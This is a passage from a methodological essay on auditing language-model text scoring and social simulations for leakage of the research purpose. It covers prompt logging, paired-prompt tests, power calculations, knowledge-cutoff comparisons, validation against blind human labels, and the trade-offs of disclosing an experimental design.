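The log should contain each request exactly as the software sent it, with the template filled in. That includes the system prompt, tool definitions, earlier turns, the ID of any stored response, the model version and the sampling settings. The researcher also saves the raw reply, even if it is a refusal. The researcher then checks whether someone rating the tone of a call would need each field. The ticker and the month-end date in the published goal-blind prompt fail this check, as would an output field called "return_signal".

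Following ordinary prompting advice can introduce a cue about the purpose of the output. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends describing the task's context in the system prompt. Its example is harmless because it describes the source of the text, a student's answers to a chatbot's questions about study goals, but not what the researchers will do with the labels. However, someone who reads "context" more broadly might add the research question.

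Models can help search a long log, but they disagree about what counts as a problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* used six models to check the instructions of social simulations for content that steers agents towards the expected result. GPT-5.6-Terra cleared 28.0% of the simulations, and Gemini-3.7-Flash 73.1%. On 33 simulations that people also assessed, the models' agreement with the human verdict averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person should therefore make the final decision about each field.

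Recording the model version is necessary but may not be enough. Ludwig and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which the same prompt gave different results from GPT-4o from month to month, with no announced change to the model. To check for such changes, the researcher can score the same 50 transcripts at the start and end of the project and compare the results. When comparing two prompts, the researcher should also alternate between them, because a silent update between separate batches would look like an effect of the prompt.

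An auditor can use the log to find a stated purpose, leftover conversation and notes inserted by the researcher's own software. The log doesn't show what a model infers from several innocent-looking fields together, or what a provider adds after receiving the request.

### Asking models what the output is for

The second step tests whether a model can infer the purpose from the request. The auditor gives the logged request to several models, each in a new session, and asks what the sender probably intends to do with the output. The question should be open-ended, because a list of options that includes "predicting stock returns" would supply the answer.

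*The PIMMUR Principles* fails a simulation if at least three of six models identify the experimenters' intent. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases, and only 37.7% of simulations passed. For a scoring prompt, the models asked to guess the purpose should include the one that produces the scores, since a more capable model may notice cues that the scoring model misses.

A control prompt is also necessary, because a model asked to guess the purpose will name something, and an earnings call suggests investing whatever else the prompt contains. The control could contain the same transcript with only a request to rate its tone. Suppose models name return prediction for 70% of 100 transcripts with the full prompt and 55% with the control (invented figures). The ticker, date and output format then account for about 15 points, and the transcript and task account for the other 55.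 If the two sets of guesses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points, so 100 transcripts are barely enough to detect a difference this large. The auditor can then remove one field at a time to find which of them reveals the purpose.

This step tests whether a model can work out the purpose when asked. It can't establish that the model considers the purpose while scoring, or that its guess changes the score.

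### Adding or removing one cue

A paired-prompt test measures the effect on the scores directly. The researcher scores the same items under versions of the prompt that differ in one respect:

| Version | Text added to the neutral prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | None |
| Repeat | None; this is a second run of the neutral prompt |
| Placebo | A sentence about how the software stores the transcript |
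| Cue | A sentence of the same length about predicting returns |

The repeat shows how much scores vary by chance. The placebo shows the effect of adding any sentence in that position. The test in which safety judges became more lenient after reading a note about consequences had no placebo. The main comparison is between the cue and the placebo, because both add a sentence but only the cue mentions the purpose.

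*The PIMMUR Principles* also tests whether the exact wording of its prompts mattered. Removing an instruction to show confirmation bias had lowered the share of agents who believed fake news by 23.3 percentage points. The researchers then rephrased the prompts, making changes about as large as the original edit, and the gap was still 16.1 points. Rephrasing also made the agents somewhat more sceptical overall, a small effect that a comparison without this check would have missed.

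Cues can be redundant. If the ticker, the date and the output format all suggest return prediction, removing any one of them may change nothing because the other two remain. The researcher should also start from a bare prompt and add the cues one at a time. A cue that shifts the scores on its own but not alongside the others is probably redundant rather than harmless.

The test covers only the cues someone thought to vary. Its results are also harder to interpret when a cue carries information the task needs, as a company's name can.

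#### How many items to score

The number of items depends on δ, the smallest average shift worth detecting, and σ, the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ,

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 7.84\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.15. Then n = 7.84 × 7.5² = 441 items. Detecting a shift of 0.01 would take four times as many, or 1,764. A pilot with about 50 pairs gives a rough estimate of σ. Part of σ is random variation between runs, which the researcher can reduce by averaging several runs of each version.

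If the 441 items show no average shift, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.014. That would be good evidence against a shift as large as 0.02, but not against one of 0.01. The formula also assumes independent items, so four calls from each of 110 companies provide less information than one call from each of 440.

Testing many cues raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if no cue has any effect. Testing each cue at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of items in the example from 441 to about 750.

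### When the average shift is zero

A cue can distort an analysis without changing the average score. Suppose a sentence about returns adds 0.05 to the scores of 50 companies whose shares later rose and subtracts 0.05 from the scores of 50 companies whose shares later fell. The average shift is zero. But if the first group would have scored 0.10 higher than the second without the sentence, the gap doubles to 0.20, and sentiment appears to separate the two groups twice as well.

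Cao and colleagues' test relies entirely on shifts of this kind. They converted the scores to percentiles within each month, so the average percentile is the same under any prompt. Diff, the goal-aware percentile minus the goal-blind one, therefore averages zero however much the sentence changes the raw scores, and comparing average percentiles would not have revealed any effect.

The researcher can find a correlated shift by regressing the paired difference on the outcome:

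$$d_i = a + b\,(y_i - \bar{y}) + e_i$$

Here d_i is the score with the cue minus the score without it, y_i is the company's return, ȳ is the average return, and e_i is the remaining variation. The intercept a is the average shift. The slope b is positive if the cue raises the scores of companies that went on to do well. In the joint-objective model of a goal-aware score, b equals λR², where λ is the strength of the response to the stated purpose and R² is the share of the variance in returns that the model can account for.

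Cao and colleagues regressed returns on Diff, so random variation between runs could produce a positive slope. Regressing Diff on returns avoids this problem because random variation in the scores is unrelated to returns.

For the slope, detecting a correlation of 0.1 between the shift and the outcome takes about 780 independent items. Share prices tend to move together, so the calls should come from many different months, and the researcher should first subtract each month's average return. It's also sensible to repeat the regression with every other variable in the planned analysis, such as industry or company size, since a shift related to any of them can change the results.

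A positive slope could mean that the model remembers returns, but also that the cue makes it read the transcript better.

### Comparing results across the knowledge cutoff

The fourth step is to estimate b separately for texts from before and after the cutoff. As in the earnings-call experiment, a slope that disappears after the cutoff suggests that the model was remembering returns.

Ludwig and colleagues give a formal condition for when a model's performance on a sample reflects genuine prediction. Let ℓ_r be the model's prediction error on text r and π_r the probability that the researcher samples that text. Let q_r be the probability, from the researcher's point of view, that the text has the training status it really has (included in the training data or not). Let q_r* be the same probability once the researcher knows that the text is in the sample. The expected total error in the sample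 then differs from the error in the population of interest by

$$\sum_r \pi_r\left(\frac{q_r^{*}}{q_r} - 1\right)\ell_r$$

The condition is that this sum is zero, which Ludwig and colleagues call "no training leakage". If the sample contains an unusually high share of texts from the training data, and the model makes smaller errors on those texts, the sum is negative and the model looks better in the sample than it would on the texts of interest. They compare this to omitted-variable bias, with membership in the training data as the omitted variable.

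Texts published after a model's weights were released satisfy the condition, as do confidential documents that never entered a public collection. A random sample from a fixed collection also satisfies it, but it's easy to misread the result as applying beyond that collection. For example, a random sample of earnings calls from 2022 and 2023 gives a fair estimate of how well the scores predict returns across all calls from those years. But the model may have learned the outcomes of all those calls, so an investor couldn't use the estimate to judge how the scores will perform next year.

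The same paper directly tests for memorised text. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 word for word, and 330 when instructed to consider nothing after the date of the bill. For 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, it completed 60 without the instruction and 73 with it. The researchers say the instruction made the problem worse for headlines, but a difference of 13 could easily be chance. An exact completion is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failed one is weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn from a document without memorising it.

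Accuracy alone is a poor test of memorization. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House in 91.2% of cases and the Senate in 92.5%, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to training leakage. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time.

Anachronisms are more revealing. In a 2024 study, Sarkar and Vafa asked Llama 2 to predict risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. An auditor could ask a similar question about a sample of calls and check the answers for events nobody could have known about at the time.

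The comparison across the cutoff can miss a purpose that biases scores even when the model doesn't use remembered outcomes, like the bet about giraffe spots. It also has little statistical power if only a few months of data follow the cutoff.

### Checking scores against blind human labels

The first four steps compare a model's outputs with each other or with later events. None of them shows whether a score correctly describes the text. To check this, the researcher needs people to label a sample.

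Ludwig and colleagues treat this as an estimation problem. The researcher wants to measure a concept such as sentiment and has a good enough procedure, usually a careful reading by an expert, that is too slow to apply to every text. The model's score is a faster substitute with unknown errors. Without a validation sample, they argue, the researcher can't tell how large the errors are or how they affect the final estimate. In their applications to finance and political economy, changing the model or the prompt changed the size, significance and even the sign of regression coefficients.

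A validation sample can also correct the estimate. A simple version for a regression slope is

$$\hat\beta = \hat\beta_{\text{model, all}} - \big(\hat\beta_{\text{model, val}} - \hat\beta_{\text{human, val}}\big)$$

The first term is the slope from the model's scores for all the texts. The terms in brackets are the slopes from the model's scores and from the human labels, both in the validation sample alone. Suppose the three slopes are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.0. In the validation sample, the model's scores overstate the slope by 0.4, so the corrected estimate is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

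The correction works whatever causes the errors, provided that the validation sample is a random draw from the texts in the analysis. This is valuable because purpose leakage can produce errors that correlate with the outcome, and these can make an explanatory variable's slope too large. Random errors usually pull the slope towards zero, so a researcher who treats leakage as ordinary noise may wrongly assume that the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. However, the correction doesn't identify the cause of the errors, since a model that misreads sarcasm could need the same adjustment as one that remembers share prices.

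This only works if the labels are blind, meaning that the people who produce them see the text and the definition of sentiment, but not the downstream use, the outcome or the model's score. Fang and colleagues list several ways to obtain labels, including having a strong model propose them for people to verify. This saves time but is unsuitable here, because the proposed labels may contain the bias that the audit is meant to detect, and a reviewer may simply accept a plausible label. People can have hindsight too. Anyone who remembers the collapse of First Republic Bank may read its last earnings call more gloomily than an investor did at the time, so it's worth asking labellers whether they recognised the company.

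Fang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how closely the model must agree with the human labels, and keeping those labels out of the prompt's examples. They also recommend dividing the sample by any subgroup that matters to the analysis, such as time period. For this audit, the periods before and after the cutoff should each have enough labels to compare.

High average agreement between the model's scores and human labels can hide errors that correlate with the outcome, just as an average shift of zero can in a paired-prompt test. The researcher should regress the difference between the model's score and the human label on the outcome, as with paired prompts. Unlike a paired-prompt test, this can detect a bias present in every version of the prompt, but human labels are usually noisier and much more expensive than a second run of the model.

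### Choices that change the conclusion

By this point, the researcher has several sets of scores for the same texts and may be tempted to keep the set that gives the clearest result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from existing social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left or right wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

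A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels turned a non-significant difference into a significant one, missed a significant difference, or reversed its direction. The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
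| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest did so in about half, hardly better than random labels. Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an accuracy score of 93% (weighted F1) did so half the time.

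These rates depend on treating the significance test with human labels as the truth. A difference with a p-value of 0.06 counts as no effect, even though a small change in the labels can push it below 0.05. False positives were most common near this threshold, at close to 70%. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates remain largely stable when they allow for uncertainty in the human results. They tested no models newer than 2025. More capable models made fewer errors, so current models may do better.

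A researcher who deliberately searched the tested combinations of models and prompts could find a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, hide 98.1% of the significant differences, and reverse 68.3% of them. These figures are high partly because the search allows so many attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests of a true null hypothesis would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But the search still succeeded in 69.7% of cases when limited to the seven best models, which a reviewer might consider a careful choice.

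The researcher should fix the prompt before looking at the outcomes. Choosing the wording that gives the largest slope makes the scores depend on returns, even if none of the prompts mentions returns. Suppose that five wordings are equally good, the true slope is zero, and the five estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.3. The largest estimate will be about 0.35 on average. The excess is smaller in practice because all five estimates use the same returns.

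The first three steps of the audit don't require returns, so a researcher can complete them and choose a final prompt before seeing any. The tests that need outcomes can use companies or months separate from those in the main analysis. If these tests reveal a problem and the researcher revises the prompt, the outcomes in the main analysis will not have influenced the revision.

#### How many human labels to collect

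Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Two statistical corrections also reduced false positives, one of them to the intended 5%, but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

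This seems to conflict with Ludwig and colleagues, who find that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from the validation sample alone. Both findings can be right, because the benefit depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. Baumann and colleagues average over many tasks, and the models did some of them badly. Some of their datasets are also small. In one set of 1,599 news articles, 1,000 labels cover 63% of the data that defined the correct conclusion, which gives the human-only estimate an advantage. With tens of thousands of earnings calls, 1,000 labels would cover only a small part of the data, and accurate model scores would add more.

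### What preregistration misses

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting the results for all of them. This makes it much harder to select a convenient result, but it can't detect bias that arises within a single call when the model receives the purpose along with the transcript.

Reporting many versions doesn't solve this if they all share the same cue. Ten paraphrases of the goal-aware prompt would all mention returns and could all produce similar, inflated slopes, which would look like a robust finding. At least some registered versions should leave out the suspected cue.

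The plan can specify which cues the audit will test, how large a shift would matter, and what happens to the analysis if a test fails. The plan should be stored where the scoring system can't open it, because an agent that reads a registration document in the project folder will have the full hypothesis and planned regression in its context.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence when it mentions the purpose or a later event, as GPT-5's did for First Republic. If it mentions neither, that means much less, as the results for the safety judges and the donation bet suggest. Reading the reasoning can therefore help identify cues for a paired-prompt test but can't replace the test.

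An outside auditor often can't see the full reasoning anyway. Some providers return a summary or an encrypted version. They may also withhold other information that an audit needs:

| What the provider may withhold | Effect on the audit |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | The auditor can't check whether a text was included |
| Changes to the model | Scores may differ between runs for no visible reason |
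| Control over sampling settings | The auditor can't remove random variation between runs |
| Text that a chat product adds to a request | The researcher's log is incomplete |

Ludwig and colleagues add that an audit can contaminate future ones. They cite an estimate that users may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by submitting them through its chat interface and API. If a provider trains on submitted data, a later model could learn the answers in a validation sample. The auditor can avoid this by never sending the human labels or the outcomes to the model, and by using a separate computer to compare them with the scores.

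Open models, whose weights are published, avoid several of these problems. The auditor can keep a fixed copy, control the settings, read the complete output and choose texts from after the model's release date. But the results apply only to the model tested, so auditing an open model doesn't validate scores from a closed one. A researcher who wants others to check the scores should produce them with an open model, if it performs well enough on the texts.

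## When withholding the purpose makes results worse

Researchers also use language models to simulate people. To estimate how a price rise would affect sales, for example, a researcher can tell a model to act as a shopper, give it one price and ask whether it would buy. In an experiment with human subjects, the researcher would hide the design, including the fact that other people see other prices. The most serious objection to keeping a model blind comes from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025), which argues that hiding the design from a model can make the results worse.

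A researcher who means to change only the price in a simulated shopping experiment may in effect change the shop too. A human shopper's income, habits and memory of past prices stay the same whatever price is on the screen. For a simulated shopper, the model has to infer whatever the prompt leaves out, and the price is one of its few clues. If cola costs twice the usual amount, the model may infer an expensive shop where competing drinks also cost more.

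The design of an experiment, such as how the researcher chose the price, is different from how its results will be used, but in practice a description of a pricing experiment makes the use easy to guess.

### Unconfoundedness

Let D be the price, Y the decision to buy, and u the other circumstances that affect the decision, such as the type of shop. The experiment isolates the effect of the price only if D is unrelated to u. Statisticians call this condition unconfoundedness. With human subjects, random assignment makes it hold on average, and the purchase rate at price D is

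$$P(Y \mid do(D)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid D, u)\,P(u)$$

where do(D) means that someone set the price, as opposed to merely observing it. A blinded model's answers may be closer to

$$P(Y \mid D) = \sum_u P(Y \mid D, u)\,P(u \mid D)$$

Here the circumstances depend on the price. The model infers the shop from the price, just as it can infer a hidden purpose from a ticker and a date.

Suppose that 90% of shoppers are in an ordinary shop and 10% in an expensive one, with these invented purchase rates:

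| Price | Ordinary shop | Expensive shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8 | 70% | 90% |
| $12 | 20% | 70% |

If the mix of shops stays the same, raising the price from $8 to $12 cuts purchases from 72% to 25%. If the $12 price leads the model to assign a 70% probability to the shop being expensive, purchases fall only to 55%, and the increase seems to have about a third of its true effect.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product is priced at $12" could mean that the price happens to be $12 or that an experimenter set it. The two readings have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt. This is true, but only testing can show whether a model will choose the wrong reading.

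A model that scores an earnings call has less to fill in, because the transcript supplies most of the facts. The problem returns if a researcher edits the transcript, for example by adding a round of layoffs to see how much the score drops. The model may infer other bad news from the layoffs, and the drop would then include the effect of what it inferred.

### Simulated demand for 40 products

Gui and Toubia chose one popular product from each of 40 categories of groceries and household goods, and set 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price. They collected 50 answers from GPT-4o-mini for each product at each price.

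The model first received a price and had to fill in other facts. At higher prices, it gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, what a competing product cost, and how many days remained before the product expired. In a real experiment, a randomly chosen price couldn't affect any of these.

They then asked the model whether it would buy, and put similar questions to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, nine of whom they excluded. As the price rose, human demand fell, but simulated demand first rose and then fell. The simulated pattern held even without the price of zero, which shoppers rarely see. Perhaps the model inferred that very cheap products were close to expiry, but Gui and Toubia didn't trace its decisions to a particular inference.

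The human subjects may have been less blind than the model. Each answered questions about all 40 products at random prices, so many probably noticed that the prices were artificial. Each call to the model included only one price. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two demand curves.

### Disclosing the design

Gui and Toubia next compared two system prompts. The blinded one cast the model as a customer. In the other, they disclosed the range of prices and explained that the customer saw only one price, chosen at random, and didn't know about the randomisation. Disclosure reduced the average error in predicted purchase rates for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

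Disclosing the design reduced GPT-4o-mini's error from 53.2 to 39.7 percentage points. Answering "50%" to every question would give an error of at most 50 points, so the blinded model did worse than a constant guess. Even with the design disclosed, its predictions of how many people would buy were still poor.

The disclosed prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior". The new role might account for some of the improvement, since an expert has a reason to think about how most people respond. Testing an expert prompt that leaves out the design would separate the two effects.

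Disclosure also helped when the model was trained further. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In a second version, they added records of real Amazon purchases, which are misleading here because they omit products that shoppers decided not to buy. The table gives the average errors.

| Further training | Tested with design hidden | Tested with design disclosed |
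| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design disclosed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design disclosed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on human answers improved results far more than disclosure did. Disclosure mattered most when the training data mixed experimental answers with Amazon records, probably because it helped the model tell which kind of data a question resembled.

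### What disclosure does to the behaviour

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) accepts that disclosure may improve internal validity, meaning confidence that the treatment caused the difference. But disclosure may also weaken construct validity, or whether the experiment still engages the process it is meant to study, because presenting a task as an experiment can change the simulated behaviour. A model told that the price is random may focus on price and produce the falling demand curve of an economics textbook. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic. Agreement with actual human purchase rates is better evidence.

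Naming an experiment can greatly change a model's answers, as it did for gpt-oss-120B in Asch's conformity experiment. Gui and Toubia's prompt is less vulnerable to this problem because the model predicts the behaviour of a customer who doesn't know the design. This approach is reasonable for forecasting sales, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a behaviour emerges in a model without prompting.

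In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They found that describing the experimental design was enough to align simulated demand with human behaviour in Gui and Toubia's task, but it wasn't enough in a game about queues.

In the game, a product is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability, and each period of waiting costs $1. Four people decide in turn whether to buy, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next person. In one condition, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, each person has a 50% chance of knowing it, so an empty queue may mean that better-informed people stayed away. In this second condition, human subjects who don't know the value are less likely to buy when the queue is empty, and a long wait deters them less.

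With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o reproduced neither effect. In its written reasoning, it treated the product as worth $1.75 on average, so it bought only at the shortest wait. Once the prompt described both conditions, the model, like people, bought less often from an empty queue when others might know the product's value. But its reasoning showed only more caution about being less informed, and didn't show it inferring anything from the queue itself. It also never bought at longer waits, although people sometimes do. If the written reasoning reflects how the model decided, describing both conditions produced a human-like result for the wrong reason.

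GPT-4o reproduced both effects only when Kong and colleagues added an instruction to consider "what the observable cue suggests" and update its belief. This nearly tells the model the hypothesis that people judge quality by the queue. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts that a study of anchoring has to show the agents an anchor, but holds that an instruction to pay attention to it violates minimal control. By that standard, the added instruction is also a violation, and the match with human behaviour doesn't show that the simulation could have predicted it.

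### Specifying the missing facts

A researcher could instead keep the design hidden and put the missing facts in the prompt. If the prompt gives the price of a competing drink, the model no longer has to infer it. Gui and Toubia tried this for Coca-Cola with 500 simulated shoppers and a competing price of $8.26. The simulated shoppers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than $8.26 and didn't if it cost more. Mentioning the competing price made it decisive, though real shoppers often don't notice what other brands cost.

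The edge is probably sharper because Gui and Toubia set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A shopper with a 60% chance of buying would then buy every time. Even so, fixing the competing price clearly changed how the model chose.

Gui and Toubia also added facts about real people step by step and compared the model's predictions with human answers from another survey. With 14 demographic facts, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how reluctantly the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. The error then rose almost steadily as they added measures such as risk aversion, numeracy and environmental attitudes, reaching 0.203 with 25 facts. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. However, they added the facts in only one order, so the error may have risen because of particular facts rather than the number of them.

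The error of 0.097 is much lower than GPT-4o-mini's 0.397 with the design disclosed and no personal facts. The comparison is rough because the human samples differ, but it suggests that one relevant fact about a shopper can help more than a description of the experiment.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, looked directly for unwanted changes in the simulated people. In one test, a model that had been given only a respondent's age and sex read a statement favouring one answer to a political question. In other tests, it talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. They then asked about traits that the treatment shouldn't affect, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If the simulated respondent's race depends on which statement the model read, the two conditions contain different people.

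The traits did shift in most of the models tested. To reduce the shift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people for more details and added those to the prompts in both conditions. General facts such as region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the shift larger at first. Facts about religion often reduced it, and so did answers to questions chosen for the topic of the experiment. GPT-OSS-20B improved little in the tests with an assistant.

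They measured the shift with a distance that is 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups with no overlap. With 30 trials per condition, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.10 on an evenly split yes-or-no trait, even if the conditions didn't really differ. For Gemini 3 Flash, which had only five trials, it would be about 0.25. More detailed descriptions make a model's answers more predictable, which reduces this chance difference, so part of the improvement may not reflect a smaller shift.

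Specifying facts can therefore reduce confounding without revealing the experiment, but it doesn't reliably avoid both confounding and distortion. The facts have to matter to the decision, and mentioning them can distort it. Negative controls can reveal the confounding, but detecting the distortion requires human data.

### How much definition an annotator needs

When a model labels texts, withholding too much can make it measure the wrong thing. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested this with three codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for human annotators. One covers promises in chat messages from an economic game. The other two cover how many steps ahead players think in a voting game and in a set of coordination games.

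They compared one-line definitions with the codebooks' full definitions and background, then added the codebooks' worked examples. The table shows how often the largest and smallest of these models agreed with human annotators (OpenAI doesn't publish GPT 5.4's size).

| Model and task | One-line definitions | Full definitions and background | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4, promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
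| GPT 5.4, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT 5.4, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, promises | 64.1% | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, voting game | 53.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, coordination games | 38.8% | 64.4% | 68.2% |

The models already had a reasonable concept of a promise, so a longer definition hardly helped, but 21 examples showed them what these researchers counted as one. The levels of strategic thinking are a technical idea from game theory, and the models needed the full text. Asking GPT 5.4 to reason at length didn't make up for missing definitions, and in the voting game it lowered agreement by 11.5 points.

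The value of background depended on the rest of the prompt. With one-line definitions in the voting game, describing only the game hurt or barely helped, while explaining the underlying theory helped substantially. With full definitions, the two larger models gained little from either, and the smaller ones did best with little or no background. Making the codebook 50% to 275% longer had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, whether the added text was relevant explanation or irrelevant material.

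Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which both human annotators agreed, so agreement would probably be lower on a full dataset that included ambiguous messages. They also report 82–88% agreement "across the four models", but that range is for GPT 5.4, and agreement fell as low as 68% for the other models.

All the relevant material varied in the study helps a model decide which label fits a message. The study didn't test a sentence about how the researcher would use the labels, so its results support including full definitions, not disclosing the downstream use. Theory needs some care because it can both explain the labels and reveal how they will be used. The prompt should include an account of what distinguishes level 1 from level 2 thinking, but not a prediction that level 2 players earn more money.

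### A definition without its use

For earnings calls, a researcher could define sentiment like this:

> Rate the tone in which the managers describe their own company's business, from −1 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). Consider what they say about demand, costs, financing and plans. Ignore the analysts' opinions. If the managers report a problem and say it is easing, count both. If they report figures without evaluating them, treat those figures as neutral.

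Each instruction settles a point on which two careful readers might disagree. For example, the rule about easing problems would apply to First Republic's remarks about its deposits. None of the instructions mention share prices or a regression. A researcher studying managers' vocabulary could use the same definition as one predicting returns, which is a good sign that the definition doesn't depend on its use.

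"Rate how encouraging this call is for investors" fails that test because it makes the use part of the definition, and a model could reasonably respond by forecasting the share price. Examples can cause the same problem. If every positive example comes from a company whose shares later rose, the examples partly define sentiment by returns, so the researcher should choose them by their wording alone.

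### When to state the purpose

If someone asks whether to sell their shares, the right answer depends on when they need the money and what for. The model should have this information, and stored memories may help provide it. A researcher who wants the best prediction of returns should also state that purpose by asking for a forecast. They should call the result a forecast rather than sentiment, and test it on months after the model's knowledge cutoff.

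A grader needs to know the criteria but not the consequences of the grade. It is less clear whether the grader also needs to know the requirements given to the author, because withholding them from reviewers had mixed effects.

A researcher running a simulation can compare four prompts that give the model the role of customer or expert and either hide or disclose the design. The researcher could then test which prompt best predicts human answers for some of the products and use it for the others.

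| Task | State the purpose? | What the model needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Yes | The person's aim and circumstances |
| Direct forecasting | Yes | The outcome and date to forecast |
| Reusable measure | No | A full definition, difficult cases and examples |
| Grading | No | The criteria and any requirements it must check |
| Simulating people | Test both | Facts relevant to the decision, checked against human data |
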